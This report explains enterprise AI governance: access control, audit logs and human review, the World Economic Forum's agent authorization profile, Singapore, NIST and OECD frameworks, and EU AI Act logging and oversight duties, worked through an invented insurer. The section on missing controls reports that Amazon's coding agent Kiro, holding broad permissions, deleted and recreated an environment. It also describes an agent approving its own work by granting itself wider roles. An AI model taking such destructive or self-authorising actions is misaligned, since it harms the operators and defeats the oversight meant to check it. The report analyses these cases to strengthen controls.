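# Role-based access, audit trails and human review in enterprise AI governance

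## The three controls and how they depend on each other

An enterprise AI governance framework is the set of rules, responsibilities, technical limits and checks an organisation uses to decide what its AI systems may do, enforce those decisions and account for the results. Automated systems already assess benefit claims, screen job applicants, approve credit and change live software. Almost every framework for governing them includes three controls. Role-based access limits who and what may act, an audit trail records what happened, and human review ensures that a person can question and reverse a decision. In many organisations, a security team manages access, engineers manage the logs and a business department supplies the reviewers, so people can easily overlook how much each control relies on the other two.

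All three controls predate AI. Accountants have long used separation of duties, which bars any single person or system from carrying out two steps meant to check each other. For example, the clerk who approves a payment does not also keep the books. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson applied the idea to software, arguing that commercial systems should tie each user to particular programs and data, split duties between users, and write enough to an append-only log to reconstruct every operation. David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn set out a formal model of role-based access control in 1992. Human review draws more on experience with automation in factories and cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating a process leaves its operator to watch for rare failures and take over when they happen. People are bad at watching for rare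 failures, and doing so for long periods leaves them out of practice at the job itself.

### Policy, control and evidence

A policy states what should happen, a control enforces it or at least makes violating it difficult, and evidence shows that the control worked on real cases. Suppose a shop's policy is that a manager must approve every refund above €500. The control is a setting in the payment software that holds these refunds until an account with the manager role releases them. The evidence is last quarter's list of large refunds with a release recorded for each, and perhaps a test in which someone tried to issue one without a release and failed. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) also separates the three. It puts policy in company-wide guidelines, and controls and evidence in separate sections of each deployment's authorization profile.

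Policies and controls are harder to tell apart in AI systems, because an organisation can give a language model its rules in plain words. A prompt that forbids an agent to use a payment tool is closer to a policy than a control, since it works only if the model follows it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, recommends access controls that stop the agent from calling the tool at all, and extra monitoring or human review wherever a limit is less reliable. It makes an exception for risks that are hard to describe with fixed rules, such as harmful content, where a model-based filter may work best.

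Human review has a similar gap between documentation and practice. In May 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, published a checklist on human intervention that calls for oversight to be clearly defined, properly documented and proportionate to the risk (EDPS, 2026). Commenting on the checklist, the law firm DLA Piper warns that a governance document may describe a person as "in the loop" when that person has little time to review anything in the actual workflow.

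### What each control does

In role-based access control, an organisation attaches permissions to roles, and people or systems get those permissions by holding a role. A hospital might let the nurse role read charts and record doses, and the pharmacist role release drugs. A nurse who moves to an office job loses the ward permissions along with the role, so nobody has to remember to remove each one. Roles can still grant too much access, so security specialists pair them with least privilege, the principle that each person or system holds only the permissions its task needs.

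An audit trail is a protected, time-ordered record from which someone can later reconstruct a decision and its approvals. If a bank customer's address changes the day before a new card goes out, the trail should show which account changed it and when, the old address, and who approved the new one. The record needs protection because it proves very little if the people whose actions it records can edit it. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company among IMDA's case studies, logs every step of its payroll agent in a form that outsiders can verify cryptographically. The log includes actions that the company's controls blocked, which may be the first sign that a limit is wrong or that someone is testing it.

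Human review means that a person examines a decision and can change it. For example, a benefits officer reads a draft refusal, compares it with the applicant's payslips, and then signs or rewrites it. Review often takes place at a checkpoint, where an action stops until a person or an automated rule allows it. Organisations mostly want checkpoints before consequential decisions, meaning those with significant legal, financial, safety or similar effects.

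The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language-model applications and found that writers often invoke human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule. The reviewer alone cannot supply the last two, because the evidence has to come from the audit trail and, in a software system, the authority to overrule has to come from the reviewer's role.

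### In, on and over the loop

A person in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect. A person on the loop monitors the system while it acts and can step in. People over the loop set the limits and review results in aggregate, without following individual decisions. The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), gives an example of each: an official who signs every benefits decision an AI system drafts, an analyst who can reverse a bank's automatic block on a payment, and an administration that lets AI rank its inspections but sets the rules, audits the results and can suspend the system.

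The labels are not standard. The Spanish portal uses "human in command" for people over the loop, while the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, an earlier framework from Singapore's data protection commission (PDPC), treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as one arrangement. Separating them is useful in practice because the analyst at the bank can help a particular customer the same day, whereas a committee that reads monthly error figures can mostly help only later customers.

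Volume often rules out individual approval. According to PDPC, the ride-hailing company Grab makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute and concluded that people could not handle them at that speed. Grab also judged that a poor match usually does little or no harm to life. PDPC classes this as having no human in the loop, although Grab keeps reviewing the model's performance, which is close to supervision from over the loop. According to the law firm Kramer Levin's summary, the EU's expert group on AI also accepted in its 2019 ethics guidelines that human intervention in every decision cycle is often impossible and not necessarily desirable.

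### Systems that recommend, decide or act

A system that recommends leaves the choice to a person. Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of the bank OCBC, uses one to read clients' tax submissions, company reports and property documents and draft a memo on where their wealth came from. Staff validate the memo and make every decision that follows. A system that decides makes the choice itself, as Grab's does when it matches a driver with a passenger. An AI agent also chooses its own steps and acts through software tools on someone's behalf. At the automation company Dayos, an agent reads each internal IT request, works out how urgent and complex it is, and can reset a password without an engineer.

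Which of these a system is depends on its delegated authority as well as its technology. Delegated authority is the part of a person's or organisation's permissions that an agent may use for a task. OCBC calls its drafting system agentic, but the system only recommends because the bank gave it no authority to do more. The Dayos agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for another 30%, and may not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) argue in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that access control in the older sense covers only the data a system can reach. An agent also needs limits on what it may infer, which tools it may use and which actions it may take, and those limits have to apply when the agent acts.

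People can also turn a recommendation into a decision if they stop questioning it. In 2017 police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that classed suspects as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending and left officers to choose between custody and rehabilitation. According to EDPS, officers frequently followed the tool. EDPS relies on observers' accounts and doesn't say how often officers disagreed, so the size of the effect is unclear. It advises organisations whose staff lean heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as though it decided alone. This still seems sensible, given automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

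### When one control is missing

In many approval steps, the agent asks a person for approval and continues after the person answers. Such a step protects very little if the agent's account can carry out the action without asking.

Something like this seems to have happened in a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays the Financial Times account, in which engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the staff member involved had "broader permissions than expected". Futurism reported that employees told the Financial Times that the company gave its AI tools an operator's permissions and that the engineers had not required a second person's approval.

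Amazon disputes much of this. In its public reply, it blamed a misconfigured role, called the event user error, and said the damage was limited to one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that the company neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted a production environment. Fortune (2026) reported in March that internal Amazon documents had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference to AI had disappeared before a meeting on the subject.

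Whether AI was to blame matters less here, because both accounts describe an operator with more access than the task required. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for production access, which suggests that review had been optional before. Amazon's reply does not explain exactly how the wider role let the change through, so the case is only partial evidence. Even without this case, it is clear that an agent that can write to the approval field, or grant itself a wider role, can approve its own work. Separation of duties forbids this, but the rule has no effect unless access limits enforce it.

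Without a record, nobody can show that the review took place, even if it did. If an applicant appeals against a refused benefit eight months later and the agency's database holds only the word "refused", the agency cannot tell whether the officer spent ten minutes on the payslips or clicked through in four seconds. The officer may not remember either, having handled several hundred other files since.

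The damage spreads to the management of review as a whole. IMDA suggests that organisations track the override rate, the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers change, along with the time reviewers take. Very few changes or very fast answers may mean that people are waving everything through. An organisation that keeps no record of reviews has neither figure and has to ask its staff whether they check. The answers can be uncomfortable. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct and only 48% always checked it before committing it. (SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells code-checking software.)

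Access limits also depend on the audit trail. If an agent works under an engineer's account, the account's log may not distinguish the agent's actions from the engineer's, and an investigator then cannot tell whose permissions to cut. IMDA recommends that organisations give each agent its own identity and record whether it acted independently or for a particular user.

The remaining case is good records without an effective reviewer. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had this problem in 2012 with ordinary software, not AI. The SEC, the US securities regulator, found that one of the firm's internal systems had sent staff 97 automated emails identifying an error before the markets opened on August 1. The emails were useful to investigators afterwards, but the firm did not act on them that day. Staff generally did not review them on arrival because the firm had not designed them as alerts,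 according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. In the first 45 minutes of trading, the firm's router sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the eventual loss exceeded $460 million.

In 2020, Ofqual, the UK exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Unlike Knight, Ofqual had people watching, but EDPS notes that its External Advisory Group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. A company can accidentally put its reviewers in the same position by giving them a role that lets them open a decision but not reverse it. Even with the power to reverse decisions, EDPS adds, staff may hesitate to overrule a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right or feel unqualified to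 challenge it.

### An invented insurer

Authority is also of little use to a reviewer who lacks time. A hypothetical insurer's AI system decides 10,000 claims a week and gets 2% of them, or 200, wrong. Some of these errors are refusals of valid claims, and others are payments the insurer did not owe.

The insurer has ten reviewers, each with 30 hours a week for review. A careful review takes six minutes, so each reviewer can complete ten an hour and the team can complete 3,000 a week, or 30% of the claims.

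Carefully reviewing all 10,000 claims, at six minutes each, would take 1,000 hours and 34 reviewers. If the insurer's ten current reviewers check every claim, they can spend an average of only 1 minute 48 seconds on each. If they spend six minutes on each claim they review, 7,000 claims a week go out unreviewed, and the insurer does not know in advance which 200 claims are wrong.

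## What the World Economic Forum and other bodies ask organisations to do

The insurer's managers must decide which claims a person checks, who may expand the system's permissions and which records the company keeps. They can find plenty of guidance, but much of it is too general to act on. In a January article, for example, the World Economic Forum (2026) urged industry leaders to monitor AI systems continuously, use adaptive guardrails and modernise human oversight of agents. *AI Agents in Action*, the playbook it published with the consultancy Capgemini in May, is far more concrete.

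The playbook completes a series of three reports. The first two defined the kinds of agent and covered how to classify them, test them and assess their risks. The playbook addresses a recurring problem for companies in the Forum's working group, which could describe what an agent was able to do but had no consistent way to decide what it was allowed to do in a particular workflow. The Forum based its method on meetings, workshops and interviews with practitioners. It presents no results from organisations that have tried the method, which it describes as an early contribution to a future standard.

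### Rules for the whole company

The Forum asks organisations to adopt guidelines for all agents before authorising any individual one. The guidelines define a few terms, including autonomy, which is the degree to which an agent decides how to reach a goal without real-time direction. The Forum distinguishes autonomy from authority. For example, a research agent that plans its own work but can only read documents has a lot of autonomy and little authority.

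The guidelines also define "consequential events", the Forum's term for consequential decisions. The definition covers reputational effects and customer-facing interactions as well as legal, financial and safety effects, so on a broad reading it would include every letter the insurer's agent sends to a customer. Each of these events needs a checkpoint.

The Forum wants organisations to ask whether they need an agent. Its test is whether people can define success without specifying every step. If the insurer pays windscreen claims from a fixed price list, ordinary software is enough and will be easier to maintain. An agent makes more sense for water leak claims, where the next document to request depends on what the last one showed.

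Each deployment also needs named people who define the agent's role, grant its authority, accept the risk, supervise consequential events and approve material changes. The deployment owner, usually from the business side, answers for the results. A separate risk owner approves the agent's initial authority and any expansion of it, and an on-call operations owner supervises the live system and steps in when it crosses a boundary. The Forum asks organisations to decide beforehand how to settle disagreements between the operations owner and the risk owner about whether to stop a profitable agent.

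Staff increasingly build agents with low-code tools, outside any approval process. The Forum would leave small local experiments alone until an agent interacts with enterprise systems, works across teams or takes consequential actions. From then on, the agent would need the same paperwork as any other deployment.

### A profile for the insurer's agent

The World Economic Forum's Agent Capability and Authorization Profile is an organisation's written permission for one agent deployment to act in one workflow. An insurer that used the same agent for household and motor claims would need a separate profile for each. Where several agents work together, the Forum treats them as one system, covered by one profile.

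The profile has seven sections, A to G. Suppose the insurer from the previous section turns its claims system into an agent that can request documents, pay claims and refuse them. A short version of the agent's profile, using the Forum's headings and invented entries, might look like this.

| Section | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Assesses household claims up to €20,000. Passes injury claims and suspected fraud to staff. Owner: head of household claims. |
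| B. Operating context | Uses the claims database, policy records and payment system, all inside the company. Handles customers' financial data in one country. |
| C. Authority and consequential events | May read policies and ask customers for documents. May pay or refuse a claim only through a checkpoint. May never change bank details or policy terms. |
| D. Controls and enforcement | Has its own account. The payment system rejects any payment without a recorded release. Operations staff can suspend the account at once. |
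| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | High risk tier. Must match the known correct answer on 98% of 2,000 past claims before release. A higher payment limit needs a new test. |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Weekly error figures by type of claim, a cause for every incident, and a new version number for every change of model or instructions. |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorization cadence | Signed by the head of household claims and the chief risk officer. Review every six months, and after any new tool or serious incident. |

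Section C also contains a register of consequential events. For each action, the register lists why it is consequential, whether anyone can reverse it, which checkpoint it must pass, who approves it and how it is escalated. Four of the insurer's entries could read as follows.

| Action | Why it is consequential | Reversible? | Checkpoint | Approver | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay up to €5,000 | Money leaves the company | Partly, and slowly | Automated rule: policy active, amount within cover, bank details unchanged | Claims operations manager, as owner of the rule | Claims reviewer |
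| Pay more than €5,000 | A larger loss if wrong | Partly, and slowly | A person releases the payment | Claims reviewer | Team leader |
| Refuse a claim | A customer may go without money the insurer owes | Yes, if someone notices | A person signs the refusal | Claims reviewer | Team leader, then legal staff |
| Send a file to an outside loss adjuster | Personal data leaves the company | No | Automated rule: adjuster is on the approved list | Data protection manager, as owner of the rule | Legal staff |

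Filling in the register is probably the most useful part of the exercise, because it helps the insurer notice differences it could otherwise miss. A wrongful refusal, for example, is easy to reverse in principle, but the insurer will only reverse it if the customer complains or a reviewer happens to look, whereas a wrongful payment appears in the accounts. The Forum requires an approver for every event but doesn't explain who that is when the checkpoint is code. Naming the person who owns the rule, as the insurer does here, seems the natural answer.

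### From draft to live operation

An organisation completes the profile in three phases, with a gate at the end of each. During system design and assessment, it finishes Sections A to C, designs the controls and tests for D and E, and prepares the approvals for G. The deployment owner and the risk owner must both approve this draft before the next phase begins. At the insurer, an engineer might object at this stage that the payment system has no way to hold a payment until someone releases it.

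In the next phase, called "prepare and deploy", engineers build the controls and test the agent in a sandbox, a copy of the working environment where it can't do anything irreversible. The Forum wants the tests to include missing information, broken tools, attacks and cases the agent should hand over to a person. Staff also rehearse stopping the agent and undoing its work. The agent goes live once the controls work in the production system, the test results meet the thresholds, monitoring is running and the responsible people have signed off.

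The last phase, monitor and improve, lasts as long as the agent is in use. The organisation repeats the tests, investigates incidents and near misses, and updates the profile whenever something material changes. Giving the agent more authority requires fresh evidence and new signatures, a step the Forum calls a promotion gate. New tools, new jurisdictions, serious incidents and changes in the agent's behaviour can all trigger re-authorisation. When the organisation retires an agent, it has to reassign the agent's tasks and revoke its credentials so that no forgotten account stays active.

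The insurer sets its own thresholds, runs its own tests and decides whether it has passed, so the gates are only as strict as it makes them. Splitting approval between a deployment owner and a risk owner partly separates their duties, but both work for the same company, which may want to deploy quickly.

### Access, records and review in the playbook

The Forum covers access mainly in Sections C and D. Agents have minimum privilege by default, and the company's identity and access management system, which already issues staff accounts and permissions, must govern every tool an agent uses. Credentials should be limited in scope and time. When several agents work in a chain, each agent's permissions also limit those of the others.

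An organisation should be able to reconstruct a consequential event from its records, including which sources and tools the agent used, which checkpoint the action passed, who approved it and what happened next. If a water-leak claim is refused, for example, the log should show whether the agent opened the plumber's report.

For review, the Forum requires every consequential event to have an assigned checkpoint and approver before Section C is complete. Its test for Section D in production includes something close to all three controls: enforceable checkpoints, tool permissions run through the identity system, and end-to-end traceability. The test also lists tested ways to pause the agent, revoke its access or shut it down safely. However, it does not specify role-based access, and its checkpoints need not involve a person.

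The Forum says that checkpoints "need not always be human-in-the-loop" and that, at scale, fixed rules in code can serve instead. This is slightly at odds with its list of roles, which assigns the checkpoints for consequential events to human supervisors. If the Forum's wording is taken literally, an organisation could pass the Section D test with no human reviewers.

Automated rules still seem right for many of the insurer's decisions. A rule can check 10,000 times a week whether a policy is active, and it will do so more reliably than a person would. It can't judge whether a pipe burst suddenly or had been leaking for a year, and a disputed refusal may depend on that. The insurer also can't leave that judgement to a second language model alone, because the Forum says that no critical boundary should depend solely on AI-based oversight for its safety.

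One reason to accept automated checkpoints is that people review poorly when they have too much to check. The Forum warns that frequent checkpoints "may risk becoming routine approvals" if the volume exceeds what reviewers can handle carefully. Attention fades over a long shift, the agent may act faster than anyone can check, and reviewers may not know enough to judge its reasoning. The Forum lists several remedies, such as rotating approvers and concentrating review on consequential events. Concentrating review helps less if an organisation adopts the Forum's own wide definition of "consequential", which covers a large share of a claims agent's work.

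### How the other frameworks compare

The Forum intends the profile to be used alongside two broader frameworks that many large organisations already use. One is the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first published in 2023. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk, and the Forum cites it for defined roles, accountability and oversight throughout a system's life. NIST asks organisations to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight, and to make someone responsible for switching off a system that does not work as intended. It lets them decide how much risk to tolerate.

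ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation runs its AI. The Forum cites it for policy, roles and operational controls. Outside auditors can certify an organisation against it, which they cannot do with NIST's framework. Certification gives customers and partners some assurance about the management system, but not about the quality of any particular decision. A certified insurer could follow all its procedures and still run an agent that wrongly refuses claims.

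Singapore's framework for agents is closer to the playbook in its level of detail. IMDA revised it in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA asks organisations to give each agent a separate identity that can be cryptographically verified and is tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and to issue and track these identities through a central system. Permissions should expire, and agents should not be able to pass them on. IMDA recommends sending reviewers short requests that make the risk clear, and possibly requiring a written justification before they approve or reject a high-risk action. If the supervisor can't be reached, the system should refuse the action by default.

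IMDA's company examples show how much discretion this leaves companies. The drug company MSD sorts agents into five levels of agency. The lowest level goes through a light approval process and the highest through an architecture review. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy can read files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a command can be permanent for that command or project. Permanent permission means fewer interruptions, but one quick approval may cover hundreds of later actions, so CodeBuddy asks again when an already approved command looks suspicious.

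At the G7's request, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, built a voluntary reporting framework for companies that develop advanced AI. This year it extended the framework to more of the industry and expanded it to cover AI agents. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (2026), the new version combines tick-box answers with written descriptions so that readers can compare organisations more easily. The OECD (2026) has also published *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which has six steps and lists the related provisions in existing frameworks for each. A company that already follows one of those frameworks can use the lists to see where its work overlaps.

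| Framework | Access | Records | Human review | How specific | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum playbook | Minimum privilege; identity systems govern every tool | Enough to reconstruct each consequential event | A checkpoint and approver for each event; rules may replace people | Detailed, for one deployment at a time | None; the organisation approves its own profile |
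| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Protection from unauthorised access, as part of security | Documentation and monitoring in use | Defined and documented oversight processes | General, for any AI system | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Defined responsibilities; detailed access rules usually come from security standards | Event logs, at least while the system is in use | Guidance suggests reviewers who can override the system | General, for the whole organisation | Yes, by outside auditors |
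| IMDA agentic framework | Unique agent identities; expiring, least-privilege permissions | Logs of actions, including the capacity in which the agent acted | Approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions; audits of reviewers | Detailed, with company examples | None; it is guidance |
| OECD reporting framework | Organisations describe their information security | Organisations describe incident management and transparency | Organisations describe their controls on agents | Questions to answer, not controls to install | None; reports are voluntary |

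### No set amount of review

None of these frameworks specifies how many claims the insurer's staff should review. The Forum sets no percentage of decisions, no minimum time for each one and no limit on a reviewer's daily load. NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 leave such figures to the organisation, and the OECD's framework asks for descriptions rather than figures. IMDA's advice on human oversight sets no required amount either. It suggests watching for a low override rate but gives no threshold. Its closest example is Dayos, where a reviewer regularly audits "a cross-section" of the IT requests that the agent handles alone, but IMDA doesn't give its size.

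There are good reasons not to set one number for both password resets and cancer diagnoses, but leaving it out has a drawback. Suppose the insurer's agent proposes 1,800 refusals and 900 payments above €5,000 in a typical week. Under the register, a person must review all 2,700, which takes 270 hours at six minutes each. The ten reviewers have 300 hours between them, so they have enough time.

If a cautious executive then lowers the limit to €1,000, the number of payments needing a release rises from 900 to 2,500. The reviewers face 4,300 decisions a week, with just over four minutes for each. The insurer's controls look tighter on paper, and Section C is as complete as before because every event in the register still has a checkpoint and an approver. None of the playbook's completion tests measures how many approvals each person will receive. The Forum's warning about routine approvals applies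 here, but someone at the insurer has to remember it and calculate the workload.

### What organisations say they do

Information on how companies apply this kind of guidance is only starting to appear. Between June and September 2026, 31 organisations submitted reports under the new version of the OECD's framework, and 26 of them build or deploy agents. The smallest efforts involve a handful of internal research agents, while one organisation has put agentic features into thousands of product releases. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), an analysis from December, found that 20 of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying risks from agents, and 16 described how they include agents in risk management over a system's life.

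Only eight of the 26 organisations described assessing the whole system, including the agent's tools, data, memory and connections, not just the model. This matters because much of the danger in the insurer's agent comes from its link to the payment system, which tests of the model alone would miss. Size doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since one of the organisations that looks at tools and connections is a micro-enterprise.

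All of these figures come from the organisations' own descriptions. For the earlier version, the OECD required each organisation to attest that its information was accurate to the best of its knowledge, which is weaker than an outside check. After the first round of reports, the think tank Brookings recommended stronger verification. Participation is also voluntary, and organisations with little to show have less reason to take part, so the true share of companies with specific practices for agents is probably below 20 in 26. But organisations may do more than they report, so the lack of a description of whole-system assessment doesn't prove that nobody does it.

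The OECD's *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (2026) draws on interviews with practitioners at 25 organisations in 11 countries, including AI developers, companies and public bodies. None reported giving an agent unrestricted autonomy. They mostly used agents for structured tasks whose results they could check and whose errors were limited or reversible. Many had the agent stop at set points for a person to review or approve its work. This matches what the Forum and IMDA recommend for early deployments. The interviews don't show how well the reviews work, since an interviewee can truthfully report a checkpoint even if staff approve everything there.

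### The moment of decision

Wang (2026) argues in *The missing layer of AI governance is the human one* that frameworks don't cover the moment when a person has to decide whether to trust an output. Wang is a chief executive who helped develop the Forum's profile and has a book on the subject coming out. Wang says regulation works at the level of markets and risk management at the level of organisations, but a doctor looking at a patient's risk score still has to judge for herself whether to trust it. The insurer's reviewer is in the same position. The profile makes her the approver of a refusal and specifies whom to ask if she is unsure, but she has to work out herself whether the agent has misread the plumber's report.

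The reply, which Wang largely accepts, is that the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and the Forum's profile serve a different purpose. They "define the perimeter" within which people exercise judgement. An organisation still has to set limits and name owners before anyone can use judgement well. Without them, the reviewer might not have the authority to stop the refusal, even if she was sure it was wrong.

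The criticism also overstates the gap somewhat. The Forum tells organisations to show reviewers where the agent is uncertain, and IMDA advises training them to recognise typical failures, such as an agent relying on an outdated policy. Both are meant to help at the moment Wang describes. One of Wang's examples is a recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped after it learned discrimination from a decade of past hiring. That looks at least as much like a failure of testing as of human review, because a recruiter judging one application at a time would have had trouble seeing the pattern.

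Wang proposes three steps for people under time pressure: limit where the system may be used, inspect what it was built on, and trace what it optimises for and where a specific output came from. The steps draw on nearly a hundred conversations over two years with people who deploy AI. Wang reports that organisations which scale AI successfully have habits like these, but does not compare them with organisations that failed, or test whether reviewers who follow the steps catch more errors.

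The insurer can do most of this once, before release. Section A of its profile already lists where the agent may not be used, and developers can document the agent's data and objectives for everyone. Only the origin of the specific output has to be traced for each claim. A reviewer with six minutes can do that only if the agent's log records which documents it relied on.

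## What the law requires of logs and human review

The World Economic Forum's playbook is voluntary, but organisations that automate decisions about people may also have legal duties. The two most important laws here are the EU AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The AI Act requires companies that use certain systems to have people oversee them. The GDPR has special rules on automated decisions, which apply unless a person plays a real part in the decision rather than just rubber-stamping it.

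### Which systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act's duties on logs and oversight apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples. Some of these are stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Others are part of products, such as medical devices, that have their own EU safety rules, which are listed in Annex I. *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), a summary by the consumer group BEUC, notes that the stricter rules also cover AI used to price life and health insurance.

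The invented insurer's household claims agent is probably not high-risk in the legal sense, even though the insurer placed it in its own high risk tier, because Annex III covers insurance only for risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover. If the same company used AI to price health policies, it would have the full set of duties.

A system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision, since the Act also covers systems that assist in decisions. A provider may judge that a system on the Annex III list isn't high-risk, for instance because it only does narrow preparatory work, but must still enter it in a public database. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital-rights groups, complains that after this year's amendment the public entry no longer has to include the provider's reasons.

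The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the definitions in its marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring model is normally both a provider and a deployer.

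### Six months of logs

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires providers to build high-risk systems that can automatically record events throughout the systems' lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations and substantial modifications, and allow both the provider and the deployer to monitor the system in use.

Article 12 specifies the contents of log entries only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing them with a database. These logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result.

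The Act expressly requires the log to include the reviewer's name for a face match but not for a refused loan. A bank could keep every log from its credit-scoring system and still be unable to tell from them who approved a refusal, unless its own policy or another law required it to record the approver's name.

Providers must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires, which can mean keeping them much longer. For example, EU rules require investment firms to keep order data for five years.

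The Act's six-month minimum is short for decisions that people can appeal. A benefits agency that kept its logs only that long would have none left for a decision that an applicant appealed after eight months. The agency would struggle to defend that period as "appropriate", but the Act lets it make the initial judgement about how long is appropriate. Keeping every log indefinitely could breach the GDPR, which forbids organisations to hold personal data for longer than they need it.

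Other rules set longer retention periods. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years. The AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, but that documentation explains how a system works in general and would not help much to reconstruct how one applicant was refused.

### What overseers must be able to do

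Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that overseers can understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly and interpret its output, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, tell the deployer which ones to put in place, or both.

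Article 14 names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. An overseer can be aware of the bias and still approve everything, and the article doesn't require anyone to measure whether that happens.

Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says that deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. A bank that trained its loan officers well and let them reverse refusals, but gave them 90 seconds for each file, would hardly be giving them that support. The Act doesn't specify how much time is enough, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

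Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or helps to make decisions about them. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a serious risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities.

To prove that an overseer has authority, the privacy professionals' association IAPP recommends evidence such as a named reviewer, the reviewer's decision authority, the conditions that trigger intervention and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It warns that companies often wrongly assume that a job title on an organisational chart is enough. The insurer's register of consequential events would cover most of the recommended evidence, but not the record of abnormal behaviour, which has to come from real cases.

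### Two people for a face match

An extra rule for remote biometric identification bars deployers from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, if a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, the stadium can't turn the visitor away because of the match until two qualified staff members have each confirmed it.

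The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that people are who they say they are, such as a gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo. A large exception also lets EU or national lawmakers drop the second check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The rule may therefore be weakest in the fields where mistaken identity can do the most damage.

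A second check also helps less than it seems to if both people make the same mistake. Two guards looking at one blurred image may both accept a false match because the two faces look alike. The word "separately" suggests that the second guard shouldn't just confirm the first guard's answer, but the article doesn't specify whether the second guard may see that answer.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

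None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 or 26.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act used to require providers and deployers of any AI system to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to support the development of that literacy, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems must still have the necessary training under a separate requirement.

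The main argument for the delay is that companies lacked the technical standards they needed. A company that follows a harmonised standard, an official European specification for meeting the Act, is presumed to comply with the matching requirements. Without one, the company has to guess what regulators will accept. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, which covers quality management, appeared only this October. The European Union adds that many national authorities were not ready and that keeping the original date would have raised costs considerably. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the final vote, reports that members approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

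EDRi and its partners object that the delay leaves people without these protections for longer in areas such as policing, health and work. They would have preferred faster guidance and better-funded authorities. They also point out that the delay gives providers a reason to launch early. A high-risk system in use before the new date stays outside the rules unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender could launch a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and run it unchanged for years. If regulators treat a new underlying model as a significant change, the incentive is probably weaker for AI agents, because their makers often replace the model.

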